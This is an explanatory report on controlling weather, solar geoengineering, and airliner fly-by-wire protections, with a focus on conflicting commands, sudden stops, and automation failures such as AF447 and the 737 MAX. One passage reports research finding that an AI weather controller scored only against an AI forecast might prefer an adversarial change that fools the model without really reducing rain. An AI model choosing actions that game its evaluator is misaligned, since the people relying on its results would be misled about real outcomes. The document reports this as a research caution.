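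With forecasts of at least four days and large enough pushes, the controller prevented nearly all extremes. With short forecasts and the smallest pushes, it prevented 40 to 50 per cent, often failing because the warning came too late. When it could push at only one point, it prevented more than 60 per cent of extremes if it chose the threatened point and about 20 per cent if the point was picked at random. Measuring the weather once a day instead of every six hours made control less successful and used more energy.

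These results assume that the controller has a perfect model of the weather. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot work if the model fails to predict the extreme event.

In *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025) tested the method on an idealised storm in a realistic weather model. Their controller could remove water vapour just above the sea each hour for three days. It learned to act about 250 km from the storm's centre, upwind of the tallest thunderclouds, and the storm weakened in every experiment except the one with the tightest limit on where the controller could act. Each intervention could cover less than 1,000 square kilometres, whereas ocean cooling in an earlier study had required an area about a hundred times larger. But the controller had to cut evaporation there by roughly 25 to 50 per cent, then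 move to a new place an hour later, and Sawada and colleagues do not claim that anyone could do this at sea.

Other researchers specify the weather they want as a set point and work backwards. In *Convex Optimization of Initial Perturbations toward Quantitative Weather Control*, Ohtsuka, Okazaki and colleagues (2024) calculated changes to a weather model's starting conditions that produced a chosen pattern of rainfall.

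### AI weather models and false solutions

AI weather models make it much quicker to search for effective ways to change the weather. In *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026) used GenCast, Google DeepMind's forecasting model, on 219 episodes of extreme rain from 2022. They changed the simulated temperature and wind at one moment and measured the rain forecast for the target area over the following 12 hours. The forecast rain fell by 31 to 85 per cent on average, depending on how strongly they intervened, but much of the missing rain appeared in neighbouring areas.

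For comparison, Ueyama and colleagues tried a method designed to fool weather models. It removed 95 per cent of the rain, which in some cases vanished without falling anywhere else. An AI controller that judged its actions only by an AI forecast might choose this method because it scores better. The researchers tested their own changes on another AI model, GraphCast, where rainfall also decreased in Indian and Brazilian cases but only partly in a Japanese one. They have not yet tested the changes in a model based on the laws of physics.

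There is some evidence that small changes found with an AI weather model can also work outside that model. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) used FuXi, a Chinese AI model, to search for the small changes that would most alter a five-day forecast of Typhoon Chanthu. The changes turned the simulated storm west instead of north and moved it more than 1,400 km off its track. They developed similarly in WRF, a physics-based model. Some of the changes were near the storm and others were in distant weather systems, such as mid-latitude waves, so a controller might have to intervene in several places at once.

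### Weather that flows in from outside

A controller that could act only near a city would also have to deal with weather arriving from elsewhere. Sawada (2026), in *Regional Chaos Synchronization towards controlling high-dimensional open environmental systems*, estimated how long it could hold one region close to a chosen course:

control time ≈ (1/λ) × ln[(γ + λ) × E_in / (b × E_out)]

- E_in and E_out are the initial differences between the real and the desired weather, inside and outside the region.
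- λ is the rate at which differences grow without control.
- γ is the rate at which the controller removes them.
- b is how strongly outside weather affects the region.

If differences double every two days, halving E_out adds two days of control. Doubling the controller's strength, γ, adds at most two days, so even a very powerful controller eventually loses control. In Sawada's simulations of a simpler chaotic system, controllers spread over the whole area could keep it on the desired course, but controllers of the same strength confined to a small square did so only briefly.

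Sawada concludes that a weather controller must keep choosing new courses to steer the weather toward, even when its purpose stays the same. As with a grid operator's routine adjustments, a safeguard would have to distinguish these updates from a person's decision to protect a different place.

### What cloud seeding achieves

Real weather modification is far more modest. In cloud seeding, aircraft or ground burners usually release particles of silver iodide. Water droplets that are below freezing but still liquid turn to ice on the particles, and the ice grows into snow or rain. Miyoshi and Sun point out that seeding works only in air that already holds enough moisture.

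Some of the clearest measurements come from SNOWIE, a field experiment in the mountains of Idaho in 2017. On three occasions there was so little natural snow that researchers could pick out the seeded snow on radar. Seeding produced roughly 120,000 to 340,000 cubic metres of water each time, but it fell over such a wide area that snow gauges recorded only 0.05 to 0.3 mm. An earlier randomised trial in Wyoming found about 3 per cent more snow from seeded clouds, too small a difference to rule out chance.

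In August 2026 the seeding company Rainmaker flew seven drone missions in Alaska, and it reported seven radar traces of seeding in its *Validation Report*. The traces are evidence that the seeding changed the clouds, but they do not on their own show how much extra water reached the ground. No independent group has confirmed the company's findings.

Reducing heavy rain is harder than adding a little snow. Hiraga, Mbugua and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Experiments of Cloud Seeding for Mitigating Localization of Heavy Rainfall*, simulated the storm that hit Hiroshima in August 2014 and added large numbers of ice-forming particles high in the clouds. The best arrangement cut average three-hour rainfall by 11.5 per cent, and rainfall in any one place by up to 32 per cent. The simulation did not realistically represent how the particles would spread, so the figures don't show what an aircraft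 could achieve.

Attempts to weaken hurricanes have been even less successful. American researchers seeded Hurricane Esther in 1961 and measured less energy in its winds afterwards. But Sawada and colleagues note that Project Stormfury, which continued the work until the early 1980s, could not confirm that seeding reliably weakened storms.

Japan now has the most ambitious research programme in this field. It is part of the government's Moonshot programme, aims to find ways of reducing the intensity of heavy rain by 2050, and funds both Sawada's and Ueyama's work. Takemasa Miyoshi, of the research institute RIKEN, argues that control is the reverse of forecasting. RIKEN's *Taming the Butterfly* (2026) explains that forecasters use measurements to bring a model closer to the real weather, while a controller would use interventions to bring the real weather closer to a model run in which, for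 example, a typhoon does no damage.

Sawada accepts the mathematics but draws a less hopeful conclusion from it. Forecasters have to adjust a model all over the globe to keep it close to the real atmosphere, and nobody can adjust the atmosphere itself that widely. He therefore recommends aiming for temporary control of small, isolated weather systems.

### Changing the city to protect

All of these experiments kept the same goal throughout. Suppose instead that a storm is heading for city A, eight days away, and a controller receives an order to protect it. The controller decides to move the landfall 200 km up the coast. If displacements double every two days, the push it needs is

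push = shift / 2^(t/2)

where t is the number of days until landfall. With eight days left, moving the storm 12.5 km is enough.

The storm is now heading for city B, 200 km up the coast. Four days later, officials order the controller to protect B. Moving the landfall another 200 km then takes a push of 50 km, four times as large as the first. If the officials wait until two days before landfall, the required push is 100 km. Each day of delay increases it by about 41 per cent.

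If the first order had covered both cities, a single push of 25 km would have moved the landfall 400 km, clear of both. The change of plan raises the total push to 62.5 km. If the equipment can move a storm by only 30 km, the second order has to arrive no later than about five and a half days before landfall. With four days left, a 30 km push would move the landfall only 120 km. The controller could calculate this deadline at the start and give it to the officials, who might then settle their disagreement sooner.

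The controller would also need to know whether the order to protect B replaced the order to protect A. If it did, the controller could protect B by pushing the storm back towards A.

Real storms do not follow such a simple formula, and acting early has its own drawbacks. A forecast made eight days ahead may be wrong about which city a storm will hit. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, longer forecasts led the controller to intervene more often and use more energy. No existing equipment can move a hurricane by even 12.5 km.

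### Who is to blame for the storm

On 13 October 1947, researchers from General Electric and the US military dropped dry ice into a hurricane moving out into the Atlantic. The storm then turned west and struck the coast near Savannah, Georgia. Many people blamed the experiment, and Irving Langmuir, the Nobel Prize-winning chemist behind it, believed the seeding had changed the storm's course. Later analysis indicated that the hurricane had begun to turn before the seeding, and meteorologists noted that a storm in 1906 had followed a similar path.

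A modern controller could leave better evidence by saving its forecasts from before and after each push. Suppose the chance of a direct hit on city B was forecast at 10 per cent without the push and 40 per cent with it. If the storm then hit B, the push would account for three-quarters of the risk. But this figure would depend on the controller's own weather model, which B's lawyers would have good reason to challenge. Officials who could have moved a storm and chose not to might also be blamed.

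International law deals with only part of this problem. The 1977 Environmental Modification Convention forbids its members to use the environment as a weapon against one another if the effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe. An understanding attached to the treaty describes "widespread" as several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" as months or about a season. The treaty's definition of environmental modification covers both cooling the whole planet and steering a storm.

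The convention does not forbid peaceful weather modification or research into it, and sets no rules for warning or compensating neighbours. A country that steered a typhoon away from its own capital and into a neighbour's would probably not break the convention unless it meant to do harm, though it might breach other rules of international law. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

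## Aerosol cooling with rival targets and sudden stops

Stratospheric aerosol injection is a proposal to cool the planet with a thin haze of reflective particles in the stratosphere, above most weather. In most versions of the plan, aircraft would spray sulphur dioxide, a gas that turns into these particles, and the haze would reflect about 1 per cent of incoming sunlight. Large volcanic eruptions have a similar effect. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, the Earth was about 0.5 °C cooler for a year or two.

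The planet's average temperature depends on how much energy it gains and loses over years, so controlling it wouldn't require predicting individual storms, whose chaotic growth makes weather so hard to steer. But a country that wanted a different average temperature would have to change it for everyone.

### A thermostat for the planet

The particles fall out of the stratosphere, and only about 37 per cent of them would remain a year after spraying stopped. Carbon dioxide stays in the air far longer, so aircraft would have to keep spraying for as long as people wanted the cooling, and spray more each year if emissions continued. Nobody knows exactly how much cooling a tonne of sulphur dioxide would produce, so researchers use feedback control to adjust the amount sprayed.

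In 2017 Kravitz, MacMartin and colleagues, in *First Simulations of Designing Stratospheric Sulfate Aerosol Geoengineering*, gave a controller three set points at once. It had to hold these values at their 2020 levels until 2099 while greenhouse gas emissions rose very fast:

- T0 is the average surface temperature of the Earth.
- T1 measures the difference between north and south. It is the average of temperature multiplied by sin ψ, where ψ is latitude.
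- T2 measures the difference between the equator and the poles. It is the average of temperature multiplied by (3 sin² ψ − 1)/2.

Earlier simulations had shown that spraying near the equator tends to cool the northern hemisphere more than the southern, which can shift rainfall, and leaves some of the warming at the poles. Because T0 alone was not enough, the controller could spray different amounts at 30° and 15° south and at 15° and 30° north.

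Once a year it worked out how thick the haze should be. It began with a forecast. The planet was expected to warm by about 0.06 °C a year, and one unit of optical depth (a measure of how much light the haze blocks) cools it by about 5.3 °C, so the haze had to thicken by 0.011 units a year. The controller then added a correction:

correction = 0.028 × (E + S)

E is the latest year's departure from the target temperature, and S is the sum of the yearly departures so far. If the first year is 0.2 °C too warm, the correction is 0.0112 units, enough for about 0.06 °C of cooling. If the second year is also 0.2 °C too warm, S doubles and the correction rises to 0.0168 units. The correction keeps growing until the error disappears, whatever caused it. Similar formulas handled T1 and T2.

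Over the 80 years, T0 typically departed from its target by 0.19 °C, T1 by 0.06 °C and T2 by 0.04 °C. The controller also corrected for an error in its forecast, which would have tilted the haze further towards the south every year.

The cooling required 51 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide in the final year, and the haze was about two and a half times as thick as Pinatubo's at its peak. Summers became too cool and winters stayed too warm because the targets covered only annual averages. Global rainfall also fell below its 2020 level. The controller did not correct these side effects because it had no targets for them.

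Kravitz and colleagues tested the controller in the same climate model they had used to design it. Henry (2023) compared two models running the same kind of strategy. One met its temperature targets, but the other still had considerable warming in the Arctic, and the real climate could differ from both.

The controller can be set to pursue many goals. *Kicking the Can Down the Road* (2024) used such a controller to aim for 1.5 °C or 1.0 °C above the pre-industrial temperature from 2035, or for 1.37 °C from 2045. But the 2017 version took about 15 years to settle, so a government that changed the target every four years would always change it again before the controller had settled.

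*Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies* (2026) analyses simulations that introduce a new target gradually, lowering it from about 1.5 °C to 1.0 °C over the first ten years. This limits how fast the command itself changes.

### What happens when the spraying stops

Suppose the haze is blocking 2 watts of heating per square metre when an order arrives to stop spraying. A simple model treats the Earth's surface and upper ocean as a single box:

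C dT/dt = F − λT

- T is the warming since the order, in kelvin (K). A change of 1 K is the same as a change of 1 °C.
- F is the heating that the haze no longer blocks, here 2 W per square metre.
- C is the heat capacity of the box, 8 watt-years per square metre for each kelvin.
- λ is the extra heat that the planet loses to space for each kelvin of warming, 1.2 W per square metre.

If the haze vanished at once, the planet would start warming at a rate of 2/8, or 0.25 K a year. It would lose more heat as it warmed, so the temperature would level off at 2/1.2, or about 1.7 K above where it began. The lag is C/λ, or 6.7 years.

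Real particles would take time to fall out. Parker and Irvine (2018), in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, calculate that 92 per cent would remain after a month and that it would take more than eight months to lose half. The last column of the table allows for this delay. All the figures exclude any warming from new emissions.

| Command | Warming if the haze vanished at once | Warming if the haze thins gradually |
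|---|---|---|
| Stop for good | 1.3 K after ten years, 1.7 K in the end | 1.2 K after ten years, 1.7 K in the end |
| Pause for six months | Peaks at 0.12 K | Peaks at 0.09 K |
| Spray every other year | Averages 0.83 K, with swings of 0.12 K | Averages 0.83 K, with swings of 0.03 K |
| Spray every other decade | Averages 0.83 K, with swings of 1.06 K | Averages 0.83 K, with swings of 0.96 K |
| Phase out evenly over 83 years | 0.2 K a decade, 1.7 K in the end | 0.2 K a decade, 1.7 K in the end |

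Switching the command on and off every year causes only small temperature swings, because the haze and the ocean smooth them out, but it halves the average cooling. A controller that could double its spraying in the "on" years would restore the average, and the swings would still be only about 0.06 K. Changes that last a decade are far more disruptive, and a decade is roughly how long a party might stay in power.

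If spraying stops for six months, the temperature peaks about two years after spraying resumes, because the haze takes time to thicken again. Officials who see the planet still warming might wrongly conclude that the restart has failed and order too much spraying.

The single-box model warms too slowly in the first year and too quickly over the first decade. In full climate models, according to Parker and Irvine, about a quarter of the eventual response to a sudden change in heating arrives within a year, half within a decade and three-quarters within a century. If the 2 watts returned at once, the planet would warm by about 0.4 K in the first year and 0.8 K in the first decade, compared with 0.2 K and 1.3 K in the box. Land warms faster than the box allows, and the deep ocean, which the box leaves out, takes centuries. Even so, 0.8 K in a decade is four times the peak rate of warming that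 models project if the world cuts its emissions very quickly.

Researchers call such a rapid rise a termination shock. Parker and Irvine set three conditions for it: the haze must be providing a lot of cooling, the spraying must stop suddenly, and it must stay off for many months. If people will accept at most 0.2 K of warming a decade, they can stop up to about 0.4 K of cooling at any time without a shock. Larger amounts must be phased out over about 50 years per degree, which gives the 83 years in the table.

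### When countries want different temperatures

Cutting emissions is expensive, so countries are tempted to leave it to others. *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2015) argues that aerosol cooling has the opposite problem. It cites an estimated cost of around $8 billion a year, which many countries could afford alone. If each country can add cooling and none can easily remove it, the one that wants the most cooling, which Weitzman calls the free driver, sets the level for everyone.

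Two feedback controllers would produce the same result. Suppose one has a target of 1.0 °C of warming since pre-industrial times and the other has a target of 1.5 °C. As the planet cools below 1.5 °C, the second controller cuts its spraying, eventually to zero, while the first continues until warming falls to 1.0 °C. The command from the government that chose 1.5 °C has then had no effect, even though neither controller malfunctioned.

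Weitzman's remedy is a vote in which raising the amount of cooling takes three-quarters of the votes and lowering it takes only a quarter. In his model, this rule is best if each degree of too much cooling does three times as much harm as a degree of too little.

For example, five blocs of equal population might want 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.5 °C of cooling. Without a rule, the last bloc imposes 1.5 °C. Under Weitzman's rule, the result is 0.3 °C, because only 60 per cent would vote to raise it to 0.5 °C and only 20 per cent would vote to lower it to zero. Weitzman admits the proposal is almost surely naive, since countries rarely accept international votes as binding.

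The rule also does not account for how quickly cooling changes. The model includes harm from too much or too little cooling, but none from rapid changes. If opinion shifted after 1.5 °C of cooling had been in place for years, members with a quarter of the votes could order all of it to stop at once. The assembly would need a separate limit on how fast the controller could carry out its decisions.

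A country that lost an argument over aerosol cooling might try to warm the planet back up. Parker, Horton and Keith (2018), in *Stopping solar geoengineering through technical means*, call this counter-geoengineering and say it could be done by adding a warming agent or by neutralising the cooling particles. They think the threat of it might deter a country from cooling the planet on its own but could also make international relations less stable.

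*Counter-Geoengineering* (2024) examines methane, a strong greenhouse gas, as the warming agent and reaches a bleaker conclusion. A country could use it to cancel a moderate amount of aerosol cooling, and other countries could not stop it without a major conflict. The temperature would then be the same as before anyone intervened, but keeping it there would depend on continued releases of both sulphur and methane.

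Weitzman assumed that reversing another party's cooling is difficult. If it were free, he writes, the outcome would be undefined. Two feedback controllers with different targets illustrate the problem. With warming at 1.25 °C, the controller aiming for 1.0 °C adds sulphur and the one aiming for 1.5 °C adds methane. Each responds to the sum of its past errors, which keeps growing, so each adds more every year until one reaches its maximum.

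### Two controllers that do not communicate

*Idealized modeling of stratospheric aerosol injection deployment scenarios with two non-cooperative actors* (Määttänen, Ravetta and colleagues, 2026) simulates two countries or groups of countries, each with its own controller and no knowledge of what the other is doing. Each actor has a maximum spraying rate. The model has separate boxes for the surface and the deep ocean in each hemisphere. Its average surface heat capacity is 7.3, close to the 8 in the single box.

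Steady commands worked fairly well even without coordination. When both actors sprayed at the equator to reach the same global temperature, they succeeded and shared the work almost equally, but Indian monsoon rainfall fell by 2.2 per cent. When each cooled its own hemisphere, both met their targets and the monsoon barely changed.

Different goals could also be compatible. In one experiment, one actor cooled only the northern hemisphere, which weakened the monsoon. Thirty years later, a second actor began spraying in the south to restore the rain. It succeeded, but had to cool the southern hemisphere by as much as the north. None of the experiments gave the actors different global temperature targets, so they did not test Weitzman's argument directly.

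Interruptions caused more trouble:

- One actor stopped for 20 years. The other increased its spraying to the maximum, which held the temperature to about 0.5 K above the target. When the first actor returned, the second was still doing most of the work and had no way of knowing that it could cut back.
- The actors took turns to stop for ten years. There was always someone spraying, but the average cooling was weaker and the temperature missed the target by about 1 K.
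- Each actor stopped for five years whenever its hemisphere became more than 0.1 °C too cool. Temperatures swung by nearly 1 K and missed the target by 0.5 K.

In the last case, the natural year-to-year variation was about 0.11 K, so an ordinary cool year could trigger a five-year stop. The stops were erratic commands because only the weather had changed. Määttänen and colleagues chose the threshold to create irregular interruptions, not to predict how governments would behave. Their controllers also could not predict one another's actions. A shared record of how much each party was spraying would prevent some of these errors.

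### How likely is a sudden stop?

Fast warming gives farmers, cities and wild species less time to adapt than the same warming spread over a century. SRM360's *What Is Termination Shock?* warns that if a large programme ended suddenly and did not restart within a year or two, it would strain the ability of societies and ecosystems to cope. Some researchers have therefore argued that aerosol cooling should be a last resort, or should never exceed an amount people could safely switch off. In 2013, Baum and colleagues considered a worse case, in which a war or pandemic stops the spraying and survivors also face rapid warming.

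Parker and Irvine accept that a termination shock would be very damaging, but think it is much less likely than earlier work assumed. Most studies simulated a huge amount of cooling that stopped instantly and for good, without asking how that could happen. An attacker would have to disable hundreds of aircraft at many airfields, and others would then have months to repair the fleet or send up a backup before the temperature rose much.

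A lack of money is also unlikely to stop the spraying. Parker and Irvine assume it would cost $50 billion to start and $12.5 billion a year after that. At those costs, the United States or China could keep spraying for less than 1 per cent of its remaining output, even after a disaster that destroyed 70 per cent of its economy. By comparison, the Second World War reduced Europe's output by 21 per cent.

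A deliberate stop would also be difficult if several countries could spray. A new government that opposed the programme could ground its own aircraft, but to end the spraying it would have to force every other capable country to do the same. Parker and Irvine expect most opponents to prefer a gradual phase-out, just as opponents of a nuclear power station do not want it to melt down.

This is a strong argument that an accidental stop is unlikely, provided the backups exist. Parker and Irvine acknowledge that people took too few precautions with the New Orleans flood defences and the Fukushima nuclear plant. They also say that a cyberattack might disable a whole system at once. Spare aircraft would be little help if they ran the same control software as the main fleet, so an AI controller would need a fallback with separate software and separate people in charge.

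The argument is less reassuring about conflicting commands. If many countries can spray, no single government can cause a termination shock, but any of them can become Weitzman's free driver. Parker and Irvine acknowledge that a country suffering from droughts caused by the haze might also be unable to stop the spraying. Restricting the technology to a few countries that agree with one another would reduce the risk of a free driver, but it would leave everyone else with even less say.

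The months of delay are useful only if someone notices the problem. In the single-box model, the planet warms by about 0.09 K in the first year after spraying stops, less than the natural variation between years. A controller that measured only surface temperature could easily miss the loss of its whole fleet, so it would have to measure the haze directly. *A proposal for the safety and controllability requirements* (2026) calls for measuring the haze's effect on incoming energy to within about 10 per cent. It also suggests limiting the warming that particles cause in the tropical lower stratosphere to 1.5 K. That temperature responds within weeks, so a controller could act on it long before the surface showed a clear change.

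The controller would also need a limit on how quickly anyone could withdraw the cooling. The limit should apply to the combined cooling from spraying and volcanic eruptions, not to spraying alone, because a large eruption adds its own haze and the controller should then spray less straight away. It should also allow faster withdrawal if the haze turned out to be more harmful than rapid warming, and governments would have to agree beforehand on who could make that decision.

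### Research, companies and bans in late 2026

No country is cooling the planet in this way, and most research is still computer modelling. According to POST's *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a July 2026 briefing from the UK Parliament's science office, the world spent about $340 million between 2007 and 2025 on research into reflecting sunlight. Commercial and philanthropic funders provided more than $60 million in 2025. The British government opposes deployment, but ARIA, a research agency it sponsors, is funding five small outdoor experiments.

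Private companies have gone further. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, releases sulphur dioxide from weather balloons and sells "cooling credits" online. Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026) reports that Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American company founded in 2023, has raised $75 million to develop its own particles and the equipment to spread and monitor them. Young's *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) reports that the company wants governments as customers. A government that bought the system would depend on Stardust for particles that nobody else makes, which would weaken the backup capacity that Parker and Irvine's argument relies on.

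Researchers, advocates and funders have also met privately in Iceland to discuss geoengineering, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). Lazard (2026) argues in *Planetary Power* that states and companies increasingly pursue these technologies for strategic advantage, while rules to govern them lag behind.

POST's contributors were concerned that no binding international framework deals specifically with this research. Members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a UN treaty, have agreed a moratorium on geoengineering that is not legally binding. *Développements récents en géo-ingénierie solaire* (Church, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the Council of the European Union called for a moratorium on deployment to reinforce the existing one. Church, who campaigns against geoengineering, wants a permanent ban, and says that African ministers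 and a growing number of small Pacific island states support an agreement not to use geoengineering. In May the UN Environment Programme concluded that the science did not support reflecting sunlight as a viable climate solution, but it called for more research.

Some American states, including Tennessee in 2024 and Florida in 2025, have passed their own bans. These can stop launches from within a state but cannot keep out particles released elsewhere. Legal researchers have concluded that international law also weighs against using the technology, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026).

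Officials may still have to respond if another country goes ahead. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026) offers four scenarios set in 2036, with a guide that officials can use to test their plans for governing aerosol injection.

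## Airliner controls that limit and combine pilots' commands

Computers have limited what airline pilots can command since the Airbus A320 entered service in 1988. The same computers combine the two pilots' commands, which sometimes conflict. These systems have prevented some accidents and contributed to others. Nobody has built a similar limit on how fast governments could withdraw aerosol cooling.

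### The stick as a request

In an older airliner, the pilot's controls move the surfaces on the wings and tail more or less directly. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the controls send electrical signals to computers, which calculate how far to move each surface. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), from the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, describes this system on the Airbus A330. Pulling the stick back commands a load factor, which is the lift as a multiple of the aircraft's weight (1 g in level flight), and moving it sideways commands a rate of roll.

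Airbus calls the full set of rules "normal law." Under it, the computers keep the aircraft within operating limits that the pilots cannot override. Airbus (2023) lists limits on these quantities, among others:

- Angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If it grows too large, the air no longer follows the wing's upper surface and the wing stalls, losing much of its lift.
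- Load factor has to stay between −1 and 2.5 g when the flaps are in, to protect the structure.
- Bank cannot exceed 67°. The load factor in a level turn is 1 / cos(bank angle), so a 67° bank already takes about 2.5 g.

Close to a stall, the pilot uses the stick to command an angle of attack instead of a load factor. Pulling it all the way back gives the largest safe angle, according to FlyByWire Simulations' *Normal Law Protections in the A320*, a manual for a home flight simulator. Airbus (2023) therefore tells pilots who suddenly have to avoid high ground to pull fully back without hesitating. Without this protection, they would have only a few seconds to find the best angle themselves, and a slightly larger angle would stall the aircraft.

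The limit on angle of attack keeps the wing from stalling, but the aircraft may still not do what the pilot commands. If the engines lack the thrust for level flight, an A330 at its largest permitted angle of attack will descend even with the stick fully back.

Airbus says accidents caused by loss of control in flight have fallen by 89 per cent in the latest generations of airliners with such protection. Airbus has an interest in this figure, and newer airliners also have different engines, instruments and warning systems from older ones, so the protection may not account for the whole decline.

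### Limits that a pilot can overpower

Boeing has traditionally preferred soft limits. On its fly-by-wire 777, the control wheel pushes back when the bank angle passes about 35°, and the column gets harder to pull as the aircraft nears a stall. A pilot can overcome both with enough force. Citigroup's trader similarly overrode the soft limits on the mistaken order.

Supporters of soft limits argue that designers cannot foresee every emergency. In 1985 a China Airlines 747 rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet towards the Pacific. The crew pulled about 5 g while recovering, twice the 2.5 g an Airbus would allow, and landed the damaged aircraft in San Francisco. Under the Airbus limit, they would have needed more height to pull out. But a hard limit on bank would probably have stopped the aircraft from rolling over.

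A hard limit makes sense when exceeding it almost never helps. A stall is the clearest example, because a stalled wing cannot produce the climb the pilot wants. The case for a hard limit on load is weaker, because airliner structures have a safety margin, and a crew about to hit the sea would be right to use it.

### When both pilots move their sticks

Airbus does not mechanically link the two pilots' sticks, so neither pilot can feel what the other is doing. If both move their sticks, the computers add the two commands and cap the total at the full movement of one stick, as FlyByWire Simulations explains. Two green lights come on and a voice announces "dual input."

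For example, let 1 stand for pulling fully back and −1 for pushing fully forward. If the pilots pull by 0.6 and 0.8, the total is 1.4, which the computers limit to 1. If one pulls fully and the other pushes halfway, the aircraft responds to a total of 0.5. If one pulls fully and the other pushes fully, it responds as though neither had moved a stick.

Adding the two pilots' commands works well enough when one pilot makes a small correction to the other's command. When they disagree, the sum can be a command neither wants. If one pilot steers left around a storm and the other steers right, the commands cancel out and the aircraft flies into the storm.

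A pilot can cancel the other stick's commands by pressing a button on their own. A red arrow then lights up in front of the pilot who has lost control, and a voice announces which side has control, according to *Sidestick Priority* on the hobbyist site a320simulator.be. The last pilot to press the button gets control, so two pilots can keep taking it from each other.

Most other airliners have linked controls, which let each pilot feel the other's push. The link is designed to separate under enough force, so that one jammed control doesn't disable both, but it can also separate when the pilots push hard against each other. According to BEA's *Dual inputs*, the co-pilot of an Air France 777 pulled up sharply during an approach to Paris in May 2022, and the surprised captain pushed the nose down. Both kept moving the controls for 53 seconds. For 12 of those seconds their columns were out of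 step, and the 777's computers used the average of the two positions.

On an ATR 72 turboprop, a link joins the two pilots' control columns. If it separates, each column moves only its own half of the tail's control surface. Near Sydney in 2014, a captain took hold of the controls without telling the co-pilot. Their opposing commands pushed the load on the aircraft past its limit, damaging the tail and injuring a cabin crew member.

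Linked controls do not seem to make such conflicts much rarer. Air France found 0.4 cases per 1,000 flights in its 777 flight data for 2022, while its Airbus fleet had 0.44 reported cases per 1,000 flights. The Airbus figure may be too low if some crews did not report them. But Airbus crews hear a warning, which most aircraft with linked controls lack. BEA thinks the industry underestimates how often pilots of aircraft with linked controls work against each other.

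### Air France 447 and the loss of protection

On 1 June 2009 an Air France A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris stalled and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the computers had switched from their usual rules, called normal law, to a more basic set called alternate law. Under normal law the plane could not have stalled, even with the stick held fully back.

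An A330 takes three independent measurements of its speed. The computers normally use the middle value and reject any that differs too much from the other two. If the remaining two then disagree, or if the speed in use drops by more than 30 knots in a second, the computers change to alternate law. Three probes protect against a fault in one, but ice can block all three at once.

The autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05. The co-pilot flying the aircraft pulled the nose up, and it climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, losing speed. It left its safe operating range in less than a minute and hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection. BEA found that the speeds on the pilots' main displays were wrong for about a minute at most, so the displays were correct again long before the impact.

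The change of law made the aircraft harder to fly just as the pilots had to take over. Moving the stick sideways now moved the wing surfaces directly instead of setting a rate of roll. The co-pilot made large, rapid movements from side to side, which the investigators concluded kept the aircraft rolling. In alternate law, the A330 could also lose speed and stall without anyone touching the stick, whereas a pilot in a conventional aircraft usually has to pull harder and harder to make it stall. Neither co-pilot had practised flying by hand at high altitude.

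The crew received a message that protection was lost, but it didn't specify which protection. The limit on load factor still worked, but the one on angle of attack did not. The investigators think the co-pilot may have shared a common belief that the aircraft could not stall, and may have dismissed the stall warning for that reason.

The stall warning then became misleading. Its software discarded angle-of-attack readings when the measured speed was below 60 knots, on the assumption that the sensors were unreliable in such slow air. The aircraft was so deeply stalled that its measured speed fell below that threshold, and the warning stopped. When the co-pilot pushed the nose down, as he needed to, the readings became valid and the warning sounded again, and at least twice he responded by pulling back.

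About a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the other co-pilot took control with the button. The first took it back almost at once, and neither announced the change. Both moved their sticks again about 40 seconds before impact. These conflicts show how badly the pilots' cooperation had broken down, but the investigators did not list them among the events that caused the accident. By the last one, the angle of attack was above 35° and recovery was probably impossible.

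### Qantas 72 and a protection that acted on false data

Eight months earlier, on 7 October 2008, another A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet on a Qantas flight from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data units began to send out brief false values. Two minutes later, the computers' protection responded to a false angle of attack by pushing the nose down, although there was no emergency.

The command lasted less than two seconds, FlightGlobal reported, but it threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. A milder command followed nearly three minutes later. *In-flight upset* (2011), by Australia's transport safety investigators, the ATSB, lists at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew members as injured. The captain said that pulling back on his stick seemed to have no effect at first.

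To guard against false values, the computers kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds when one sensor's reading jumped away from the others. This worked against a single spike. But if a second spike arrived 1.2 seconds after the first, the computers accepted it because they were just starting to accept new readings again.

The ATSB knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. Airbus then redesigned the calculation so that false data from any one unit could not affect it (ATSB, 2011).

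Software changes that would make one of the two A330 accidents less likely would make the other more likely. If the computers turn off protection at the first sign of bad data, pilots will more often have to fly without it, as on Air France 447, while protection that stays on longer will more often act on false data. Better sensors reduce both risks, but no software setting removes them.

### The 737 MAX

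Boeing's 737 MAX does not have full fly-by-wire controls, but a program called MCAS can push its nose down. Boeing added MCAS because the aircraft's larger engines changed how it handled at high angles of attack. In 2018 and 2019, MCAS contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

The aircraft has two sensors for angle of attack, but MCAS used only one on any flight. When the reading was too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal part of the tail by up to 2.5° to lower the nose. If the pilots corrected this with the electric switches on their control wheels, MCAS tilted the tail again five seconds later. Pulling back on the control column stopped other automatic tail movements on the 737, but not those made by MCAS. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

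On Lion Air flight 610 on 29 October 2018, the sensor in use read about 21° too high. Indonesia's accident investigators found that a repair shop had probably set it incorrectly. The captain corrected the tail more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea. The day before, another crew had experienced the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely after switching off the electric motor that moved the tail.

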